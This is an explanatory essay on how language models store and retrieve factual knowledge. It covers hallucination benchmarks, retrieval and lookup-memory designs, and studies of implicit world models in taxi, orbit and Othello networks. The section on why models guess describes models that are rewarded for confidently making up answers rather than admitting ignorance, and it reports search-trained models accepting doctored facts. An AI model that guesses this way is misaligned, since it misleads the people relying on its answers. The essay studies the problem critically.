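Language models' most persistent failures are on facts that few texts mention. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered around 25% of questions that had about ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. They calculated that if only size were increased, a model would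 need over 10¹⁸ weights to do well on the questions with the fewest such documents.

That extrapolation now looks too pessimistic, since models have become far better at obscure questions without growing nearly that large. Better data and training probably account for much of this improvement. But size still matters for facts that can't be inferred from other facts. A model can often work out a chemical property from general principles, but it has to memorize the birthday of a provincial mayor. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* relies on this dependence to estimate a model's size from the obscure facts the model gets right.

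### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact often makes something up instead of declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons, one for each main stage of training.

The first stage teaches a model to produce text that resembles its training data. Suppose the data mention many people's birthdays, and 20% of those people have a birthday that appears exactly once. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of the share not seen at all. The model can learn what a birthday looks like, but it can't infer a particular person's birthday from a pattern. If it always answers in the style of its data, with suitable variety, it will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

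Later stages could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right thus gains by answering, and developers who want high scores will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With confidence *p*, the expected score for answering is then

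*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and at 90% it costs nine.

This explains the incentive, but a model also needs some way to tell what it knows. The Anthropic researchers found part of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activity that leads to "I can't answer" was on by default, and a familiar name suppressed it. The model could answer wrongly when it lacked a particular fact but the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. People make a similar mistake when they confidently misremember which films an actor was in.

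### AA-Omniscience

The firm Artificial Analysis measures both knowledge and guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools, as Artificial Analysis explains in its methodology. They cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group of subjects made up of science, engineering and mathematics. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

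wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore leaves out every question that the model got right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, and a partly right answer or none to the other half. A model that answered 99% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

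When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of only 26%, so knowing many facts is clearly a separate skill from declining to answer when unsure.

Scores had risen a great deal by late 2026, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's two Gemini 4 models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026), and those for GPT-6.2 Astra from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy, is included for comparison.

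| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65–79% | 59% | about 12–21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

The approximate figures follow from the published ones. Artificial Analysis also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply an accuracy of about 65%, and Fable 5.2's net score of 67 implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on accuracy, behind Fable 5.2, so its accuracy must be between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

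The best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai's scheme, and Fable 5.2 leads comfortably. With a three-point penalty, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models are almost level. With a nine-point penalty, which might suit a question about drug doses, Argon would lead and Fable 5.2 would score well below zero. The models might answer differently if they were told about the penalty.

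How often a model guesses also depends on more than what its weights contain. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, though the weights are presumably the same. So many models guess more often than they have to, which supports Kalai's view that developers could reduce hallucination by changing what they reward.

### More than a person, less than a library

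A single language model almost certainly already has broader factual knowledge than any one person. AA-Omniscience has no published human score, but human experts tend to do badly outside their own fields. Artificial Analysis reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, people with PhDs in the relevant subject score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. A good tax lawyer may well beat Fable 5.2 on tax law, but probably no one could score 79% from memory across tax law, pharmacology, programming and history.

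This advantage is limited to what people have written down. A model that can describe how to bleed a radiator may still know less than a plumber about what to do when the valve sticks. Models also make some simple mistakes that no expert would. But the standard for premise 3 is usually an individual person, and by that standard knowing too few facts is no longer a good reason to deny that a model is generally intelligent.

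Humanity as a whole knows far more. Wikidata, a public database of basic facts about people, places and things, contains only a small part of what people have recorded. Even so, Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion weights, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize every fact in it, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* notes.

Books give another rough measure. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million different titles. If each has 500,000 characters, and each character carries about one bit once predictable spelling and grammar are removed, the books total about 8 terabytes. That is over 30 times what a trillion weights can hold at 2 bits each. Books repeat one another a good deal, so the distinct facts in them would take less space, but the count leaves out journals, court records, software and most of the web.

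Developers could in principle close a gap of this size by building larger models. Too little repetition may be a bigger obstacle than too little space. A fact that appears in one obscure parish history gets far fewer than the 100 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li measured only 1 bit per weight. Developers could have software rewrite such texts many times for training, but that would be expensive for facts that hardly anyone will ask about. Letting the model look them up is usually cheaper. Neither approach helps with what a furnace operator knows but has never put into words.

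## Search and lookup memory: knowledge kept outside the main network

Looking a fact up also avoids problems with storing it in the weights that are unrelated to capacity. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so a model trained in March has no information about an election in April. Developers can train it further, but this is expensive and carries risks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, cites findings by Gekhman and colleagues that models are slow to learn unfamiliar facts during further training, and that training them on new facts can make them hallucinate more. Knowledge in the weights is also hard to check, because they don't record where a fact came from. An editor can quickly correct a web page, and a reader can see who published it.

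Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that knowledge in a language model's weights is only a "hazy recollection" of the training documents, while text in the context window (the text the model can take into account at one time) is more like working memory. Patel compared the storage per token in a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The model learned from 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.07 bits of weights for each one. While answering, it keeps 320 kilobytes for each token in the context window, about 35 million times as much. Most of this is intermediate results, since a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, but the model can use them directly.

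### How retrieval works

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Dante Alighieri was born in". With retrieval, it first writes a query, such as "Dante Alighieri birth date". A search program then scores stored passages against the query. One common method, BM25, favors passages that contain the query's rarer words. Leaving out an adjustment for length, a passage's score is roughly

Σ log(*N*/*n*) · *f*/(*f* + *c*).

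The sum runs over the words in the query. *N* is the number of passages in the collection, *n* is the number that contain the word, *f* is how often the word occurs in this passage, and *c* is a constant. In a collection of 134 million passages, the first factor is 0.7 for a word that appears in half of them and 11.5 for a word that appears in only 1,340. The second factor keeps a passage from ranking first just because it repeats one word. Other search programs turn the query and the passages into lists of numbers and pick the passages with the most similar lists, so "birth date" can match "was born in".

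The software puts the best passages into the context window next to the question. Attention can then copy "1265" from a passage to the position where the model is writing its answer. The weights have to contain the ability to read but not the date, so editing the passage can update the answer without changing the weights.

An agent (an AI model that uses tools over a series of steps to complete a task) can read the first search results and search again for whatever is missing. Long tasks produce more text than the context window can hold, so agents also write notes to a file and read them later. A coding agent might record that a certain test fails whenever the clock passes midnight, and a fresh copy of the model can use the note the next day. But notes preserve only what the agent put into words, so they are a poor way to pass on tacit knowledge.

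### Small models with search

Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, taught models to search from the beginning of their training. They used another model to insert search queries into ordinary documents where a lookup would help, each followed by text that a search program had found. The new models were trained to write the queries and predict the rest of each document, but not to reproduce the retrieved text, so training put less pressure on them to memorize facts.

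One of these models, with 400 million weights and web search, had a higher average score on eight sets of factual questions than a model with about 3 billion weights and no search. The smaller model took about 6,700 times less computation to train. At 2 bits per weight, its weights could store at most 100 megabytes, slightly less than Landauer's estimate for a person. Yandex's researchers also found that their smaller model with search did much better on short factual questions than their larger model without it.

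These comparisons favor search, because most of the questions have short answers that somebody has already published. Search is a cheap substitute for a larger model on such trivia, but the smallest models still do poorly even when they can search. In another of Ponkshe's experiments, a model with 360 million weights and access to search answered only about 12% of single-fact questions and 6% of questions that combine facts.

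### What a searcher already has to know

The main objection to relying on search is that a system needs a good deal of knowledge before it can look anything up. Someone whose calf swells after a long flight, and who has never heard of blood clots, may search for "calf strain", find a page of stretching exercises that seems to fit, and never learn that they need a doctor. They have to know enough to ask the right question, recognize a relevant answer and judge whether to trust it.

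How much a model gains from a search engine depends partly on how well it writes queries. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested two models of similar size on French trivia, with and without a search engine. Search raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 47% to 79%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 51% to 63%, probably because Qwen wrote better queries. In Ponkshe's experiments, models answered more questions correctly when a stronger model wrote their queries. The models trained to search from the start gained less from this help, so training can teach part of the skill. Searching more doesn't necessarily help. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), where every model used the same search engine, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the search test but searched less often than the other top models.

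Models can also have trouble recognizing whether a document is relevant. Researchers at Yandex gave a model factual questions along with documents that covered related subjects but did not contain the answers. Its score fell by 30–40%, though it would have done better by ignoring the documents. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%.

Ponkshe and colleagues gave models doctored passages, such as one that put Albert Einstein's birth in 1889 instead of 1879. The models trained to search switched to the false answer more readily than conventional models did. They count this as a strength, because a model that uses search has to accept new evidence when the facts change. But a model that accepts whatever it retrieves has no defense against a false page. A reader who remembers that Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905 would have reason to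 question the 1889 date, since it would make him 16 at the time.

The objection is right that search can't replace all stored knowledge, but the knowledge it calls for is mostly an outline of many fields. A doctor who has forgotten a dose can look it up safely because they know what the drug does and roughly what dose would be absurd. Yandex's researchers aim for a similar division, with broad knowledge in the weights and search for rare or recent facts. Such an outline is far less than all human knowledge, so the objection gives little support to premise 3, that general intelligence requires knowledge of that breadth.

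### Facts in a separate table

Some designs make the lookup part of the network's calculation. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, DeepMind's RETRO. As RETRO processed a text, it fetched similar passages from a database of 2 trillion tokens and used attention to draw on them. It predicted text in a standard collection about as well as GPT-3, with 1/25 as many weights.

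Memory layers replace the database of text with a table of keys and values that the network learns in training. They work much like the feed-forward blocks that store facts in an ordinary transformer, but they have far more rows and use only the few whose keys best match the input. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer without one and ran twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes versions with several million keys.

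Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, makes the lookup even simpler. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary models waste computation recognizing familiar phrases. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented Wales as a country in its first layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only in the sixth layer. A table could supply the same information in one step.

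Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. With about 100,000 distinct tokens, there are some 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, too many for each to have its own row. A fixed calculation called a hash therefore assigns each phrase a row number. Different phrases sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses eight tables with different hashes for each length of phrase and joins the results. From the joined list it computes a key *k* and a value *v*. If *h* is the list of numbers at the current position in the text, the network adds α*v* to *h*, where

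α = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*).

Here *h* and *k* are rescaled to a standard size, *d* is the number of entries in each, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. (A small filtering step is left out.) The number α acts as a gate that is close to 1 when the retrieved material fits the context and close to 0 when it doesn't, for instance because an unrelated phrase shares the row.

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many feed-forward blocks, or "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. To build the Engram model, they removed 17 of the 72 experts that the model could choose from and used the same number of weights for a lookup table instead. The two models had the same total size, about 27 billion weights, and did about the same amount of computation per token. A third model had a larger table.

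| Test (% correct) | No table | Table of 5.7 billion weights | Table of 18.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

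In this experiment, moving facts into a table improved reasoning more than it improved recall of facts. Recall improved only a little, presumably because the experts that Cheng and colleagues removed had also stored facts. They attribute the gain in reasoning to the work that the table saves the rest of the model. The fifth layer of the model with the smaller table was most similar to roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one, which left more layers for harder problems. The largest table helped with obscure facts but not with competition mathematics, and it lowered the programming score, perhaps because that model needed more training.

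Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in a trained model. Its score on TriviaQA fell to 29% of its previous level, while its score on a reading test, where the answers were in the text, fell only to 93%. This is a harsh test because the model had learned to depend on the table, but the contrast suggests that much of its factual recall had moved there. The table can also be kept in ordinary computer memory instead of the AI chip's scarce memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. A table with 100 billion weights stored this way slowed a model by less than 3%.

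Other developers have had mixed results with similar tables. The Chinese company Meituan put over 30 billion of one model's 68.5 billion weights into them. In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this model but advise against putting more than half of a model's weights in tables. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model with 125 billion weights and another 51 billion in tables. Larger tables kept improving its predictions of text, but its scores on other tests leveled off. *Think Twice* (2026) reports on two models that used Engram-style tables. Training pushed their gates almost shut, and the gates' averages were still no higher than 0.0141 when it ended. The first layers of those models already combined neighboring tokens, so the lookup added more noise than information.

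Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, found that adding a lookup memory to existing models corrected some errors in scientific reasoning and caused others. One model's accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on questions about laboratory procedures but fell from 63% to 56% on a chemistry test, where scores varied by several points between runs. Whether storing facts in a lookup memory helps reasoning therefore seems to depend on the rest of the network and on the task.

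This kind of table also does less than a search engine. It looks up exact phrases, so "Princess of Wales" and "the woman who married Prince Charles in 1981" lead to different rows. Its contents are learned in training, so they go out of date like the other weights and are no easier to check.

### Learning after training

Karpathy complained to Patel that models lack continual learning: "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Continual learning is hard because each weight helps store many facts, so training on new material tends to damage old knowledge. Memory layers might reduce this damage, because each training example changes only a few of their rows.

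In continual learning, facts are probably easier to acquire than skills. A new employee who makes the same kind of mistake several times usually gets better at the work, in ways that are hard to write down. An agent can read a note about its last mistake, but it starts each task with the same underlying skills unless somebody retrains it.

### The cognitive core

Karpathy thinks models would be better off with fewer facts in their weights. In his view, learning to predict the internet teaches a model both facts and ways of solving problems, and the facts can get in the way because the model relies on them when it should be reasoning. People are bad at memorizing, which forces them to look for general patterns. Karpathy therefore wants to extract a "cognitive core", which a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes as a model with a few billion weights "that maximally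 sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

Karpathy told Patel that in 20 years a model with a billion weights could hold a productive conversation. It might not have a particular fact stored, but it would detect that and look the fact up. Current models are so large partly because much of the internet is junk, and they use most of their weights to compress it. Larger models could first select better training text and then train the small one. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that this kind of training, called distillation, works well because the small model learns from all the probabilities that the large one gives to possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the correct token alone.

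There is little evidence that memorizing less makes a model cleverer. Engram's gains in reasoning are loosely consistent with the idea, but Engram moved facts to another part of the model rather than removing them. Ponkshe's models are a closer test because they had memorized less than conventional models, as their worse results on factual questions without search show. Their general language understanding and commonsense reasoning were slightly worse than those of conventional models at first and about equal after further training. These models had at most 3.3 billion weights and relatively little training, so larger ones might behave differently.

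Karpathy would leave some knowledge in the core, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason internally. At 2 bits per weight, a core with a billion weights could store 250 megabytes, twice Landauer's rough estimate of what a person remembers. A successful cognitive core would therefore count against premise 3, but it wouldn't show that intelligence is possible without knowledge.

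### A store that machines share

The web pages that agents search were written for people, and every system has to interpret them afresh. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Eric Drexler, 2021) proposes storing knowledge in a form better suited to machines, called quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). These replace words with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meanings) and replace grammar with graphs that link the embeddings. For example, an entry about a worn bearing could link an embedding of the noise it makes to the cause and the repair, though no English phrase describes the noise exactly.

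The fuller report, *QNRs*, proposes a store that is both a literature, which machines read and add to, and an associative memory, which they search by similarity. Individual systems would still need their own skills. Drexler wants machines to write things worth keeping, which would partly answer Bakshi's complaint that AI systems use the products of human knowledge without helping to make them.

QNRs are an untested proposal. Retraining a model can change what its embeddings mean, so old entries might become unreadable or misleading. People also can't read lists of numbers, so errors would be harder to spot than on a web page. If these problems can be solved, the store would do for machines roughly what Henrich's collective brain does for people, except that any one machine could search all of it.

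### Otto's notebook

The question of whether a system "holds" what it looks up has long been asked about people. In their 1998 philosophy paper *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful information in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They argue that the information in his notebook works like her memory, and "it just happens that this information lies beyond the skin" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*).

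The philosopher Brie Gertler calls this claim about beliefs more contentious than the paper's other claim, that a device such as a calculator can be part of someone's thinking. Clark and Chalmers don't apply the claim about beliefs to everything a person could look up. They set out conditions that Otto's notebook meets: he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without question, and wrote the entries because he accepted them. An agent's own notes come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the web doesn't, because strangers wrote it and a sensible agent often doubts it.

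Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the now-standard objection that a notebook may be closely connected to Otto's thinking without being part of it. They argue that ink marks have meaning only because people agree on how to read them, whereas thoughts have meaning without such agreement. This is a reasonable ground for calling the notebook a tool, but it helps less with language models. Both their weights and the pages they retrieve get their content from human writing, so it is unclear why only the weights should count as the model's own knowledge.

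The answer matters for scoring tests, and one prominent test of AGI bars search for this reason. It matters less for premise 2, that no single system could "hold or acquire" a stock of knowledge like humanity's. Even if the web is only a tool, a system that can search it can acquire almost any published fact when needed. Premise 2 is therefore weak for published knowledge, and a defender would do better to rely on unwritten or private knowledge.

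## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: does stored knowledge amount to a world model?

A system that can access almost any published fact may still be bad at predicting what will happen next. One dataset of Manhattan's road network has 4,580 intersections, so there are about 21 million possible trips from one intersection to another. Someone who memorized directions for every trip would know far more facts than someone who learned only the 9,846 stretches of street that join the intersections, but only the second person could easily plan a new route when a street closed.

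The second person has a world model of the streets. A language model's weights can store individual facts, but those facts may or may not fit together in this way. Researchers have mostly studied this question in small networks trained on one subject, where they know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, written as sequences of turns such as "north" or "east". One set contained 2.9 million shortest paths. A second contained 31 million shortest paths computed after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained 91 million random walks. The researchers then trained transformers to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the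 turns so far, without giving them a map.

The networks learned the city by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. A probe, a small separate program trained to read information from a network's internal numbers, identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

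Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's ability to produce legal next moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would still make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore applied two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different places and a continuation is possible from only one of them, the network should accept it after that route and reject it after the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, and checked whether it still produced a valid route.

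| Routes used in training | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The test of whether the model treats the same place alike is strict, because a single disagreement about how a route can continue counts as a failure. The detour results are harder to attribute to a strict test. The shortest-path routes averaged about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would put a detour in roughly a third of trips. The share of valid trips fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one detour usually made a trip invalid.

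Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that a network's routes implied. Even the map from the network trained on random wandering had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the strange streets.

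The training routes seem to matter a great deal. The networks trained on varied traffic and on random wandering both had 1.5 billion weights, but only the one trained on random wandering could handle detours. It had more data, and its data also included bad turns and what came after them. Training only on efficient routes does little to teach a network how to recover from a wrong turn.

Language models of the time had similar trouble with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it accepted the same further clues for both sets in only about a fifth of cases.

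### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers falling objects and tides. The force between two bodies is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also got as far as Newton.

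Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. If the network already represented masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples to learn a simple function of them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it estimated the rest badly.

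A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and a program that searches for a formula to fit the forces the network predicted. An orbit reveals little about the mass of a light planet, so the training data included two true forces from each test system. Within a system, the network then had to learn only the effect of distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. The task was feasible, because the same program recovered Newton's law all five times from forces produced by a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

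Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which could have stated Newton's law. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models seem to have stored the law without using it, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. The test also covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

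Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the transformer's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and its internal representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distance so poorly can hardly compute a force that depends on it.

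Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. What it learned then depended on how far back it could look. With 100 past positions, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two are enough in Newton's physics because, over a short interval Δ*t*,

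**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)(Δ*t*)².

Here **r** is the planet's position and **a** is its acceleration. The two positions give the planet's speed and direction, and the current one determines how strongly the star pulls on it.

So an ordinary transformer can represent Newton's forces. But the researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of the law, and all their simulated stars pulled equally strongly, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The network with the longer window also predicted orbits more accurately. An ellipse is a good model for predicting orbits, though it wouldn't help predict how a passing star would pull the planet off course. Vafa is therefore still right on the narrower point that excellent prediction doesn't show that a network has found the law behind the data.

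### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that networks do form world models comes from Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colors of the discs, which depend on all the earlier moves.

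Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or the board. Training reduced the share of its first-choice moves that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. Memorization can't explain this, because when they removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data, by leaving out every game that began with one particular opening move, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

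They then trained probes to read the board from the network's internal numbers. The best got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. They also changed the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite color. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the board information in those numbers to choose moves.

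These probes were themselves small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that such a probe might work out the board on its own. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answers this by showing that a much simpler probe, which only multiplies and adds, can recover the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Adding suitable numbers to the network's internal state also changes its moves as expected. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a guess at the board that ignores all color changes, and finds that the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99%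 accuracy in recovering the board.

As with the taxi routes, the result depends on the training data. Vafa and colleagues applied their two tests to Li's networks. The network trained on random games did well and produced nearly perfect games even when the researchers changed its moves. Another, trained on championship games, usually treated identical boards differently and failed as soon as they changed its moves. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games show fewer kinds of position. But the network also trained on only about 110,000 of these games, so the lack of variety may not fully explain its failure.

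Even the better network gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that this probability stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% near the end. In their orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to output the whole board. The boards often contained wrong discs but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves, which suggests that the networks had kept only as much of the board as their original task required. This partial knowledge was still useful for other tasks. After retraining to judge which color had more discs, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves was 96% accurate, against 75% for one that started from scratch.

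*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports tests of chess networks with 86 million weights against opponents designed to expose errors in the networks' implicit rules. For most of the networks, at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time. A network can therefore follow the rules in ordinary games and still have gaps in its world model that an adversary can find.

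The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but argues that calling this a world model doesn't by itself establish any further kind of understanding. A system might also reason well with a model it already has but be unable to build a new one, so some tests require systems to learn the rules of unfamiliar games.

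### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked what a capable agent must have learned. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices, without looking inside the agent.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and that the door then swings shut. The agent has a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then get at most *k* openings from 100 pulls, or turn right and then get more than *k*. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose its first turn based on which result is more likely. If *k* is 10, it should turn right, and if *k* is 60, it should turn left. The value of *k* at which it switches, divided by 100,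 estimates the probability that the door opens. Repeating this for every situation, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

In symbols, let *P* be the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and let *P̂* be the estimate. Suppose that for every goal made of up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. (This limit on how far it falls short is what "bounded regret" means.) Then

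|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If *P* is 0.3, *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. Raising *n* to 10,001 lowers that limit to about 0.007. For rare events, the error can be much larger relative to the probability. If *P* is 0.001 and *n* is 101, it can be nearly 0.005, almost five times *P*. A very capable agent may therefore know little about rare accidents.

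The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and doesn't choose at random. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the rules never change. Reachability fails in a world where people can die or a vase can break for good. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see everything, provided *δ* is below one half. But the goals still refer to the hidden states, so the agent may have to achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes also warns that the extension to hidden states might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly.

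Richens and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. The model's average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The result depends on the agent having a wide range of goals. A second theorem in the paper shows that even a perfect agent needn't learn the probabilities if all its goals concern only the next step. The theorems are therefore compatible with the taxi results, in which the shortest-path network was good at a narrow task but failed at related goals that involved detours.

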